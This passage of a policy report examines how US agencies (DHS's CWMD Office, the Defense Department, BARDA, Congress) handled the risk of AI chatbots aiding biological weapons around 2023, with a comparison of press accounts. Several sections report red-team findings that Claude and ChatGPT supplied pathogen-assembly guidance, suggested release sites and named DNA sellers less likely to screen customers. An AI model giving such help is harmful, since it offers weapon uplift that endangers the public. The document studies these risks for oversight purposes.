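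Callahan thought the greater danger was three to five years off, when AI's help might extend from the screen to the laboratory. Attackers usually need a laboratory, but "cloud labs" let customers run experiments remotely on someone else's machines. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported the office's warning that such services could hide the making of weapon components. The office wanted more oversight of them.

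Callahan was less worried after working on the report. She told Nover that AI was still early in its development, that developers were keen to cooperate, and that the government could stop an attacker at many points between an idea and a weapon. She wanted to add more such points.

Several of the recommendations are about the testing of chatbots:

- The government should create evaluation standards for language models, made up of questions and "thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses".
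- It should develop a standard framework for releasing models, with evaluation and red-teaming by third parties beforehand and reports on hazards afterwards.
- It should train model evaluators and red teams to recognize CBRN threats, provided they pass background checks or obtain security clearances.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported these details and added that it was unclear what the evaluation standards would involve. The office also wanted to keep some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's virulence, out of public databases that developers could use to train AI. The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW, as Defense One reported, that the office would look for ways to carry them out through existing federal groups and White House-led work, and would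 add AI to its regular threat assessments.

### Why the office advised against government red-teaming

Callahan said on the podcast that the report recommended giving developers guidelines, benchmarks and a list of things to look for so that they could red-team their own models, rather than having the U.S. government do it. This position is surprising because the office was responsible for advising the Secretary on biological weapons, and especially because some developers had asked it to look at their models.

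All the companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test for dangerous capabilities. Callahan found that some had hired chemists and biologists for this, while others relied on their ordinary safety and security staff. She believed they wanted to do the right thing but did not quite know how.

She then drew on her work with companies in the early 2000s on the rules for online advertising, which the industry wrote for itself to avoid legislation. The rules were vague, so every company applied them in its own way and claimed to comply, which led to a "race to the bottom". She wanted to give AI developers a common standard before the same thing happened. Mayorkas's view that regulation reacts too slowly to new threats led her away from new legal powers, at least at first.

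There are good practical arguments for this division of labor. Developers release new versions every few months, so a government team that tested one version would soon have to start again. A company's own staff can test a model throughout its training and change it when they find a problem. Most companies lack government experts' knowledge of which details matter most to someone building a weapon, but many can use it at once if the experts turn it into guidance. The office had about 240 employees and had lost a tenth of them by February, so it could hardly have tested every important model.

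Callahan also wanted the government's experts to work with the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute to produce unclassified advice that did not itself serve as instructions for misuse. If the government had tested chatbots with classified questions, it might have been unable to show the results to the engineers who needed them.

But Callahan's advertising story also suggests that common guidelines wouldn't be enough. She said the self-regulation of the early 2000s lacked both clear standards and real enforcement, and guidelines would help only with the standards. A company that tests its own model can still run too few tests, stop when the answers become awkward, or describe the results too favorably. Tammy Haddad, the podcast's host, told her that nobody was really judging whether companies kept their promises. Callahan replied that the commitments might have some legal force and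 that Congress could fill any gaps later.

Writing the standards also requires testing. A model that gives a dangerously useful answer to a certain question one time in 20 will fail a single-attempt test 5 percent of the time and a ten-attempt test about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Whoever writes the standards has to choose the number of attempts, decide how far testers may rephrase a question and judge which answers are too dangerous. Those choices are difficult to make well without trying the questions on real models. An office that left all the testing to companies would depend on them for the evidence behind its own rules.

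The office's findings suggest a role for government testers. In its report, the office raised concerns about uneven access to CBRN expertise, and it proposed to address this by training outside red teams who hold clearances. The government already employed people with the knowledge and the clearances. Testing by a federal team would also have given the White House evidence that did not come from a company with a product to sell.

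Callahan's reasons make a strong case for common standards but a weaker one against government testing, because an agency can both set standards and test models. It could, for instance, test a few of the most capable models each year to check the companies' results and improve the guidance. The recommendation for third-party red-teaming shows that the office accepted the need for outside testers but preferred that they not be federal employees.

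### The end of the office

Congress never gave the office the long-term authority Callahan had asked for. After President Trump returned to power in 2025, his administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, came close to closing it, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. The outlet reported that the office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, and that Senator Rand Paul had held up its renewal.

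The office nevertheless kept working through 2025. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports 1,020 operations, exercises and other events, and says that BioWatch was running in 32 metropolitan areas. The list covers detection equipment, training and exercises but does not mention AI.

In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles introduced a bill to extend the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office until 28 February 2027 (congress.wiki, *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress instead broke up the office in that year's spending bill for the department. Its staff, money and functions went to other parts of DHS, according to Coyle's blog post of 19 May, *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency took over training, and Customs and Border Protection took the machines that scan vehicles and cargo for radiation. Neither of these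 transfers, the only two Coyle describes in detail, involves AI. A civil service coordinator replaced the Assistant Secretary, which Coyle expects to weaken the work's influence within the department.

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office no longer exists, but in July 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) still listed a research account under its name, with money available until 2028.

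Elsewhere in the department, Wilkinson reported, officials from the Science and Technology Directorate said in September 2026 that biosurveillance was now one of the directorate's top three concerns and that they planned to invest heavily in it. The directorate had just opened a prize competition for AI methods that help identify biological threats, and it was considering new sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle for testing detection technology.

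## The Defense Department's chemical and biological defense programs

In August 2023, about ten weeks before Biden signed the order, the Defense Department published its first full review of its defenses against biological threats. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had commissioned it in November 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Defense's *2023 Biodefense Posture Review* (2023) covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and proposes reforms to prepare the armed forces for threats up to 2035. It is the department's fullest public statement on biological threats from the months when developers and outside researchers were testing chatbots.

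The text mentions AI by name only twice. In a general paragraph on emerging technologies, the reviewers listed it with big data and genomic modification as something that could "significantly influence" the CBRN environment. They expected these technologies to bring better military and civilian products as well as new threats from states and others. Their examples of threats came from biology and manufacturing. Research on life-saving drugs could help an enemy develop stronger agents, and automated biology facilities and 3D printing could let a weapons program operate on a smaller scale. None of the examples involved a model giving someone advice. The other mention is about using AI to develop drugs and vaccines.

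The reviewers were much more specific about foreign governments. They reported the US assessment that North Korea and Russia have offensive biological weapons programs, and raised concerns about Iran and China. They also warned that advances in peptide synthesis, which builds short chains of amino acids, could let states make enough toxin for military use instead of just targeted killings. They said less about other attackers, noting that a number of terrorist groups had sought biological weapons and that advances in biotechnology could make such weapons easier to develop and use. Chatbot testers were investigating a very similar concern, but the reviewers linked it to synthetic biology, not AI.

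The review's timing may partly explain this. The reviewers credited two outside reports with "critical and significant insights". One covered an industry roundtable that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory held in March 2022, and the other was a summary of expert views from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, dated 9 June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five months after the second report. The department then had about nine months to add something on chatbots before it published the review, including five after OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4. But adding a new subject would have been difficult because so many offices had to agree on the document.

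The reviewers also wanted the department to prepare for unknown agents instead of planning around a fixed list of known ones. The chatbots of 2023 mostly offered attackers knowledge about pathogens that scientists had already described. Officials focused on novel agents may have seen this as an old problem, even though the number of people who can use a known agent matters as much as the number of agents.

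### Who would have been responsible

The reviewers wrote that the national biodefense strategy gave the department one "singular, lead role", which was to deter biological attack. But an annex lists five tasks that the department leads, sometimes with other agencies. They include helping foreign partners find and destroy biological weapons, and strengthening the treaty that bans them. The treaty work includes preventing others from acquiring such weapons. Testing chatbots for biological misuse would fit there better than anywhere else on the list, though that would be an unusual reading of a task about international agreements.

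Deborah Rosenblum, the assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, described the review's purpose even more narrowly on 23 August at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Newly Released Biodefense Posture Review* (2023), she said a "singular focus" of the review was to find out what US forces abroad would need to detect a biological threat and continue their mission. An army in the field has more to fear from another state's weapons program, which already employs trained scientists, than from an amateur who gets help from a chatbot, who is mainly a danger to civilians.

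The reviewers found that the department had all the legal authority it needed, but that its biodefense offices were only loosely connected. No official below the deputy secretary had overall responsibility for coordinating them. The Chemical and Biological Defense Program mainly dealt with deliberate attacks, and the Defense Health Program mainly with natural disease. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded basic research and new technology, and a newer program tracked outbreaks. Requests for new equipment went to separate boards, one for weapons and another for natural disease.

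A chatbot doesn't fit well into any of these programs because it is neither a pathogen nor protective equipment, and testing one properly takes biologists, people who understand language models and someone who knows how attackers work. If the programs had disagreed about who should do the testing, the question would have gone to the deputy secretary, who was running the whole department.

Rosenblum called this a "fundamental governance problem" and said that good work went on in separate centers without senior leaders knowing about it. The deputy secretary made an exception to her own rule against new committees and set up a Biodefense Council, with Rosenblum as its executive secretary. The council had a year to prepare an action plan and had not met as of 23 August. Biden signed the order 68 days later, so the council had little time to take up a subject that the review had barely mentioned.

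Poor coordination better explains why the department had no common position on chatbots than why a single office might not have tested one, since no office needed a council's approval to repeat the MIT exercise. Lack of money is also an unconvincing explanation, because such tests were cheap. J. Stephen Morrison of CSIS said the President had requested $812 million in new money linked to the review. That request had not yet been approved, but Rosenblum said Congress had already added almost $1 billion over five years to the Chemical and Biological Defense Program, largely for work on medical products.

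### A question about AI

At the CSIS event, the moderator, retired admiral Thomas Cullison, asked the officials about possible tipping points in biological threats, including "the advances in artificial intelligence, how does that play into things?" He then immediately asked why the department had done the review at that time.

Rosenblum answered the second question by talking about the lessons of the pandemic and about "revolutionary technologies" that brought other disciplines into biology, a description that could include AI. Neither she nor the other panelists mentioned AI by name during the rest of the hour. Three senior officials had a chance to mention any interest in the subject and didn't, but this is only weak evidence of what they thought, because Cullison had asked several things at once and they might have answered a direct question about chatbots quite differently.

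Brandi Vann, Rosenblum's deputy, said that technology was lowering the "barrier to entry" for unusual biological experiments. Chatbot testers worried about the same barrier, but Vann was concerned about accidents. She expected more laboratories to do risky work and wanted better safety standards worldwide.

Rosenblum also asked the audience for help. She asked researchers to call her before they published, and promised to meet them. "You guys are closer to the labs than we necessarily are," she said. Before joining the government, she had been executive vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and she knew how much research went on outside government. RAND, which had the kind of researchers she was inviting to call, was then seven or eight weeks from publishing the early results of its chatbot study.

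### What the department used AI for

The programs already used AI for their own work or planned to. According to the Department of Defense, the Chemical and Biological Defense Program wanted to use AI and machine learning to develop medical products faster and find new uses for existing drugs. It was also working with industry and universities on computer models that would improve how medical products are made. Another project would put algorithms into the electronic health records of military patients to spot outbreaks early.

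Scientists judge such projects by whether a drug works or an alarm goes off in time. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) illustrates how AI can help vaccine designers. In early 2020, researchers needed about six weeks after the release of the coronavirus's genetic sequence to publish the structure of its spike protein, the part that most vaccines target. AI tools could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. Such projects gave the department scientists who could have graded a chatbot's answers, but counting the projects as misuse tests would overstate the department's record.

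The review is a limited guide to what individual offices were doing. According to a footnote, it considered only research programs that fall "squarely within biodefense". That would leave out work by the department's AI staff, including the task force on generative AI that the department created the same month. The review is also a statement of policy, not a list of projects. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, for instance, helps other countries secure their laboratories, and Richard Johnson, who was in charge of policy for that work, told the CSIS audience that he had just visited projects in South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. A few staff members at the agency or at the Army's Chemical Biological Center could have spent a week questioning GPT-4 without the review mentioning it. The review is good evidence that chatbots were not a priority for the department's leaders in August 2023, but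 it can't establish that nobody in the department had tested one.

### The study that the order required

The order directed the department to hire the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity. The National Academies list the department as the study's sponsor and identify the contract as W911NF-23-D-0002, from the Army Research Office. The number is formatted like that of an umbrella agreement from fiscal year 2023, so the department may have placed the study under an existing agreement.

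Officials from the department and the White House briefed the study committee in public on 21 June 2024 and asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design led the 12-member committee, which reviewed the scientific literature and held three public meetings between August and October. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), a National Academies news release, announced the finished report in March 2025, almost two months after the order was revoked.

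The National Academies set narrower terms for the study than the order did, limiting it to transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic. A strict reading would have excluded anthrax, one of the best-known biological weapons, because it does not readily spread from person to person. The committee also considered more local threats. But it excluded ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and other general language models, as the National Academies explain in the introduction. It included models trained on biological data and considered how chatbots might one day help people operate other biological software.

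The committee thanked the department for its guidance on the study's scope, but did not say who first proposed leaving out chatbots. The choice was easy to defend because the order had emphasized models trained on biological data, but it meant that the only study the order assigned to the Defense Department largely left out the products that OpenAI, Gryphon, the MIT class and RAND had tested.

### Findings on design tools

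The committee wanted to know how much AI adds to what someone could already do in biology, which is the same idea as uplift. It estimated this from published research instead of measuring it with volunteers. It divided the work of engineering an organism into designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and found that AI helped most with ideas and design. The National Academies summarize what the tools of the time could do in three kinds of harmful project:

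| Project | What AI tools could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a toxin | Design new toxins and redesign known ones | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more dangerous | Perhaps predict a few specific traits linked to virulence | Too little data; many interacting causes |
| Designing a new virus | Nothing yet | No known dataset suitable for training such a model |

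Toxins were the most immediate concern. The committee warned that AI-designed toxins might get past the companies that screen DNA orders. A toxin is also much easier to make than a virus, since it can be a single protein.

Someone would still have to make and test whatever the software designed, which the committee regarded as a major barrier. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* made the same point about AI-generated DNA sequences, which have only predicted value until someone produces and evaluates them. The committee thought that automated laboratories might lower the barrier, but found that they still needed a lot of money and human labor.

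The committee also heard that safeguards could hinder defensive research. Jason McLellan, whose research on viral proteins contributed to the COVID-19 vaccines, said vaccine researchers had tried to use AlphaFold 3 on mpox. The developers had blocked work on certain viral sequences, and the researchers waited several weeks for access. The Defense Department could easily run into the same problem because it develops vaccines against dangerous pathogens, so the sponsor had a practical reason to ask about benefits as well as risks.

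### Findings on chatbots

The National Academies committee briefly discussed chatbots in a chapter on the stages of biological engineering, although they were outside its scope. It acknowledged the concern that someone could get guidance on a biological weapon from a general language model and so need less expertise. It criticized the MIT exercise because the students' prompts were "highly guided and detailed" and may have contained the information they were asking for.

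This objection is serious because, if a question names the right virus and technique, a correct answer is little evidence of what the chatbot would have told someone who knew neither. But the objection does not apply to RAND's study, which scored finished plans instead of a chatbot's answers. RAND had published its final results more than a year before the committee's report. The committee did not discuss them in this passage, although they would have supported its cautious view.

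The committee also doubted that language models could plan an experiment. It cited research on planning problems to argue that current models "cannot reason well", and considered reasoning essential for working out a scientific protocol. But an attacker who already had a published protocol might need only the kind of troubleshooting help that Gryphon had described. The committee was judging the models of 2024. It expected them to improve and thought future versions might become partners in scientific reasoning.

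### What a literature study could show

Biden made the decision to commission a study, so it is not evidence that the department preferred a study to testing. He had given the Energy Department the job of building tests, and a second team doing the same work might have seemed wasteful. The National Academies could also offer some things that a test could not. Their committee was independent of the companies, its report was public, and it could examine many kinds of biological software without producing any dangerous designs.

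But a literature study is limited by the tests that other people have published. The committee found fault with the MIT prompts but could not rewrite them and run the exercise again. The report also came more than 16 months after the order, which was slow by the standards of the field.

The committee saw no classified information and did not intend its report as a threat assessment. The report is therefore probably little evidence of whether the department had secretly tested chatbots.

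### Later plans for testing

A year after the order, Biden divided the testing of AI models among agencies in a memorandum on AI and national security. The National Academies list the tasks that involved biology. The AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department was to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models, including tests of whether they could speed up work on biological weapons. The institute and the Energy and Homeland Security departments were also to plan classified tests of models' ability to create or worsen chemical and biological threats, and Energy was to set up a pilot project with facilities to run them. The Defense Department only had to be consulted on the plan for classified tests, but it had a larger part in developing protective tools, such as better screening of DNA orders and faster development of medical products.

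In March 2025 a National Academies committee proposed a bigger role for the Defense Department. It recommended that the department and the AI Safety Institute continuously watch for new biological data and new AI abilities, using what it called an "if-then" strategy. If researchers learned which viral sequences make a disease more severe, for example, the two agencies would evaluate whether AI models could now predict or design that severity. If a model appeared that could reliably produce a working new virus, they would assess the risk of its use in weapons. The committee suggested that the agencies could run these evaluations in an isolated computing environment.

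The plan relies on data as an early warning, which makes sense for design tools. AlphaFold, for instance, depended on a public database of about 200,000 protein sequences with known structures, and anyone watching that database could have seen that such a tool might be possible. The approach would work less well for chatbots, which learn biology from the same large body of text as everything else. There may be no new dataset to serve as a warning, so an agency has to question the latest model directly to find out what it can explain.

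## BARDA and the health department

BARDA had less reason than the Defense Department's programs to test chatbots, because other officials decide which threats it works on. Before BARDA buys a product for the national stockpile, two cabinet departments normally decide which agent is dangerous enough to matter and whether the country needs a medical product against it. A chatbot that helps people make weapons would be most relevant to the first decision, which the law assigns to DHS.

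### From a threat to a contract

Congress created the process in the Project BioShield Act of 2004. Hospitals and patients would rarely buy a treatment for a biological weapon, so companies have little reason to develop one. Under the act, the government promises to buy these treatments. The health secretary can commit money to a product that still needs up to ten years of development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

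Smallpox, for example, no longer occurs naturally, so a vaccine or drug for it has almost no ordinary market. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security assesses "current and emerging threats" from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) agents, then determines which agents present a material threat, meaning a threat to the US population serious enough to affect national security. The Secretary must use all relevant intelligence available, including classified reports. For smallpox, officials would want to know who might hold samples of the virus and who might be able to make it.

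The health secretary then assesses what would happen to Americans exposed to the agent and decides whether countermeasures, such as drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests and other devices, are necessary. The need is easy to show for smallpox, because it spreads from person to person and most younger Americans have never been vaccinated. Next, the health secretary checks which products already exist. If none is suitable, the two secretaries can ask the President to approve a public call for one. In their proposal, they estimate the number of doses and the price, and set minimum standards of safety and effectiveness.

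Before the department buys a product for the stockpile, the health secretary has to consider how much is needed, whether a company could deliver that amount within ten years, and whether the product has other significant buyers. BARDA oversees these purchases and all of the department's other BioShield contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. The department normally pays on delivery, but a contract can allow an advance of up to 10 percent and milestone payments of 5 percent each, up to half of the total.

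In BioShield's first decade or so, the department committed about $3.3 billion under the program to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. By 2018 BARDA had also sponsored the world's first approved smallpox treatment, according to its parent office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Congress added a separate clause requiring the health secretary to keep enough smallpox vaccine in the stockpile.

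### What a chatbot would change

If a test in 2023 had shown that a chatbot could guide a novice through making the smallpox virus, DHS would have needed to know, because an attack would have become more likely. The later steps would have changed much less. The health secretary has to judge the consequences of exposure, which don't depend on who made the virus. Even if the chance of an attack had doubled, containing an outbreak of a given size would have required the same number of doses. The finding might have raised smallpox's priority or persuaded Congress to spend more, but BARDA would still have been buying vaccines and drugs.

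BARDA's founding law would also make it hard for the agency to justify testing what a chatbot tells an attacker. The U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* defines BARDA's main activity as work that mostly comes after basic research and preclinical development, when a company has to get a product approved and manufacture it at scale. BARDA can also fund "research tools", which include computer software, but only if the software helps to discover, develop or make countermeasures. For example, it could pay for an AI model that designs vaccines.

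BARDA's silence on chatbots is weak evidence of neglect, because BARDA could do its job well without considering them. DHS's silence is stronger evidence, because its Secretary has to decide which agents are material threats.

This defense is weaker for the rest of the health department. The U.S. Code requires adequate consideration of "emerging threats" and "advanced technologies" when the health secretary reviews the national stockpile. An official doing that review in 2023 could reasonably have asked whether AI had changed the threats, though the answer would more naturally have led to a different vaccine order than to a test of GPT-4. BARDA can also support early products against threats that the health secretary considers a significant risk to national security, so the department makes some judgments about threats itself rather than leaving them all to DHS.

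BARDA also has more reason to worry about design tools than about chatbots. A chatbot that explains how to grow a known virus doesn't make the existing vaccine less useful. If someone used a design tool to alter the virus so that the vaccine no longer worked, the stockpiled doses would be much less useful. The purchasing process is poorly suited to a new agent because it starts with DHS identifying a specific agent as a threat.

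### BARDA's own use of AI in 2022 and 2023

On 14 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, the head of BARDA's CBRN division spoke at a webinar on the agency's priorities for the year. *Interpretation of BARDA's Priorities for 2023* (Houchens, 2023) describes a model in which partnerships with private companies "drive innovation off the bench to the patient". BARDA's AI projects from this period fit that model.

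In one project, BARDA supported the medical software company VisualDx in developing software that analyzes images to help people check whether their symptoms match smallpox or mpox, a related disease. *BARDA Partners with VisualDx*, published on the company's consumer website, Skinsight, presents the work as a possible model for tools that developers could quickly adapt to a future outbreak. BARDA ran the project through DRIVe, a program it had launched by 2018 to find early-stage ideas.

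Another company with BARDA's support, Ad Astra Diagnostics, received clearance from the Food and Drug Administration in late 2023 for a blood test. BARDA was interested in tests that measure the body's response to an infection, which can show doctors how severe the infection is. In a post about the test, ASPR (2026) called AI central to this approach and promised results in less than three minutes. The post appeared more than two years after the clearance, so it is better evidence of how ASPR talks about AI now than of what it thought in 2023.

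Both projects used AI to recognize illness in patients. There is no public record from these two years that BARDA or ASPR tested a chatbot for biological misuse or paid anyone else to do so.

### A Senate bill on AI and biological weapons

In July 2023 Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, tried to give ASPR responsibility for that subject through the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). They formally introduced the bill on 19 July, two days before AI developers made their voluntary commitments at the White House. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw, also from opposite parties, sponsored it in the House, according to the law firm Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

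The bill was about a page long. It would have required the head of ASPR to assess and otherwise address the risk that advances in AI could help someone develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons, deliberately or by accident. The senators gave large language models and open-source models as examples, so the bill would have covered chatbots.

The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act did not require ASPR to test any models. ASPR could have met its duty under the bill by reading other people's studies and interviewing experts, much as the CWMD Office later did for its report under the order. The bill also set no deadline and provided no money. AGORA is an online collection of AI laws and proposals, and its entry on the bill describes a summary in the National Health Security Strategy as compulsory. But the bill lists the summary among the things that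 ASPR's work "may include", so the public might never have seen the results.

The assessment would have been unusual work for ASPR, whose duties in the U.S. Code include organizing federal medical teams and overseeing the development of countermeasures. Markey and Budd may have chosen ASPR more because they sat on the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, which handles legislation on the health department, than because of the office's expertise. Their bill also made the assessment part of a duty that ASPR's head already had, so ASPR could perhaps have started it without waiting for Congress.

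### What the sponsors thought was missing

Senators Markey and Budd mainly wanted the government to understand the risk better. *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023) cited growing warnings that AI might let people with limited technical knowledge design dangerous weapons. Markey said the government "has fallen behind before in addressing the grave risks posed by emerging technologies" and should not repeat the mistake. Budd said it "should begin to prepare now", which suggests he thought preparation had not started.

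Neither senator named an agency that had failed to act or said he had asked the agencies what they were doing. Senators write press releases to win support for their bills, and Markey and Budd may not have known about unpublished work. Their statements are good evidence that some legislators saw a gap more than three months before the order, but much weaker evidence that the agencies had done nothing. In June, Markey and Senator Gary Peters had asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, for a detailed assessment of the possible harms of generative AI.

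The two senators also introduced a companion bill, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act* (2023), which would have required the health secretary to write a strategy for dealing with AI threats, including the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. This risk was much closer to BARDA's usual work, since a resistant pathogen might make existing drugs useless.

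A third proposal got further. On 6 September the Senate health committee sent it to the full Senate as section 407 of the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023), a large bill to renew the government's public health emergency programs. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407* (2023), would have directed the health secretary to seek a contract with the National Academies within 45 days for a study of AI and health security. The order later gave a similar task to the Defense Department, and the National Academies left chatbots out of their study for Defense. That would have been harder under section 407, which specifically mentioned large language models.

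Section 407 would also have required a summary of "any ongoing Federal activities" to identify, understand and reduce these risks. That summary might have shown much of what the agencies were doing in 2023. But even if Congress had passed the bill on 6 September and the department had signed a contract 45 days later, the study would not have been due until October 2025. The department would then have had another year to report on what it had done in response.

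### What happened to the bills

The risk assessment bill never left committee. ProPublica's page on the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) shows no major action after its referral on the day it was introduced, and AGORA lists it as defunct. Most bills die in committee, but the order may also have made this one seem less urgent, because it required a similar assessment from DHS, which already judges which agents are material threats.

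The renewal of the emergency programs failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Senate and House could not agree on a bill, and the old authorization lapsed in 2023. In late 2024 negotiators put the renewal into a bipartisan health package, but the package failed, as the Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Twenty years of PAHPA* recounts. Section 407 expired when that Congress ended. The companion bill on a health department strategy was reintroduced in the next Congress as S. 501.

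In 2026 Representatives Neal Dunn and Lori Trahan started work on another renewal and asked outside groups for suggestions, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials. They could use the renewal to revive the proposed study of chatbots, but it would now start about three years later than the Senate committee intended.

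### The health department since the order

The health department has continued to work on biological risk since the order, but the government's testing of chatbots has developed mainly at NIST, in the Commerce Department. The biologist Steph Guerra, who had previously worked on biosecurity at the White House, said in RAND's 2026 podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* that she had "built out the federal government's capacity" at NIST to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities.

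The health department's largest recent step on biosecurity was about research in general. In July 2026 it announced a government-wide policy on the riskiest life-science experiments. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must identify and manage the risks before the government awards money. They judge a project by its possible consequences instead of checking it against a limited list of pathogens.

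This approach makes more sense as AI begins to produce organisms that no list could include. In 2025 the National Academies found that no AI tool could design a new virus. A year later Homeland Security News Wire summarized a paper in *Science* by King and colleagues, who had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked. These viruses do not infect people, but the experiment shows how quickly a judgment about AI and biology can become outdated. But the new policy applies before the government funds a project, so it would not stop a private individual from asking a chatbot for help.

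The government still gets some of its information on the subject from developers. In August 2026, UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, relaying a *Washington Post* article, reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats. It did not name the agencies, though the health department would be a natural choice for such a briefing. It also reported that a former health official who had led the accelerated development of a coronavirus vaccine was now at the Pentagon, helping to use AI to develop protection against pandemics and biological weapons.

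In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), which followed a public meeting in June, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for the government to invest in both AI-assisted countermeasures and the evaluation of models. The commission, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, wrote that language models could now give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. BARDA's established role covers the countermeasures, but Congress or the health secretary would have to give the department the job of evaluating models, which it did not have in 2023.

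## Government bodies that dealt with the question before the order

White House staff were discussing chatbots and biological weapons about six months before Biden signed the order. They heard from people who had tested the models, and in July 2023 they got seven AI companies to promise further testing. By October, an unnamed part of the US government was also a client for work on the same risk. Some officials clearly knew about the problem and took it seriously, but none of this proves that a federal employee had asked a chatbot a biological question.

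### The box of test tubes

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon went to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building to brief White House officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a box holding a dozen test tubes. A chatbot had supplied the recipe, and the tubes contained ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly.

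Riley Griffin, who reported the story, explained its background in Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024). She first heard about the briefing from government officials who attended. She traced it to Gryphon's red-teaming for Anthropic, in which Casagrande's team spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had hired him for this work, which makes it more likely that the company paid for the tests. Griffin said that the chatbot also suggested where to release a pathogen and which sellers of synthetic DNA were less likely to check on their customers. The advice about sellers prompted Casagrande to assemble the box, which he called a stunt.

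The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) described a much larger role for Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT classroom exercise. Esvelt had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. ChatGPT gave him accurate instructions and told him which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box. A colleague, whom the newspaper did not name, then took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

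| | Bloomberg (2024) | The New York Times (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who carried it in | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt |
| Chatbot | Not named for the box; the story begins with tests of Claude | ChatGPT |
| Contents | A dozen test tubes with synthetic DNA | Test tubes with unassembled biological pieces |
| Date | April 2023 | 2023, "nearly three years" before the article |
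| Officials present | Not named | Not named |

The two accounts almost certainly describe the same event, and they fit together if Casagrande was the unnamed colleague. Griffin's sources in the room would have seen who carried the box but might not have known who packed it. If Esvelt packed it, Bloomberg's version combines two separate pieces of work, Gryphon's long series of tests on Claude and an academic's demonstration with a competitor's product.

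Neither Bloomberg nor the *Times* identified anyone at the meeting. Many White House staff work in the building, so presidential advisers are the most likely audience, but officials from DHS or the health department could also have attended. Without an attendance list, it is impossible to say whether the CWMD Office or BARDA learned anything from the briefing.

The box was weak evidence of what chatbots could do for an attacker. Esvelt is a genetic engineer who had been warning about synthetic biology for years, so he knew what to ask and could tell whether the answers were right. The *Times* does not describe a comparison with a search engine or a textbook. The pieces were also unassembled, and turning them into a working virus takes laboratory skill that nobody demonstrated at the meeting. If Esvelt bought the pieces from ordinary suppliers, which neither account states outright, the box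 was better evidence of a weakness in the DNA trade. Section 4.4(b) of the order, on screening DNA purchases, later dealt with that weakness.

The box still seems to have made a strong impression. Griffin said her reporting suggested that these first briefings were "the beginning point of a massive undertaking by government". But the documents that DHS and the Defense Department published over the next six months contained little about AI and biological weapons, so they do little to support that description. The officials who saw the test tubes may have applied what they learned to the White House's own policy work, including the July commitments and the order, without asking any agency to run tests.

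Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Biden who now advises Anthropic, also told CBS News that the risk was something "we were very alert to in the Biden administration", AlterNet reported. He cited the order's own passage on biology as evidence, so the remark gives little information about what officials did earlier in 2023.

The public learned of the briefing 16 months later, and only because officials talked to a reporter. Casagrande had left it out of his Senate statement. Similar meetings could easily have taken place without anyone outside government hearing about them.

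### What Amodei told the Senate

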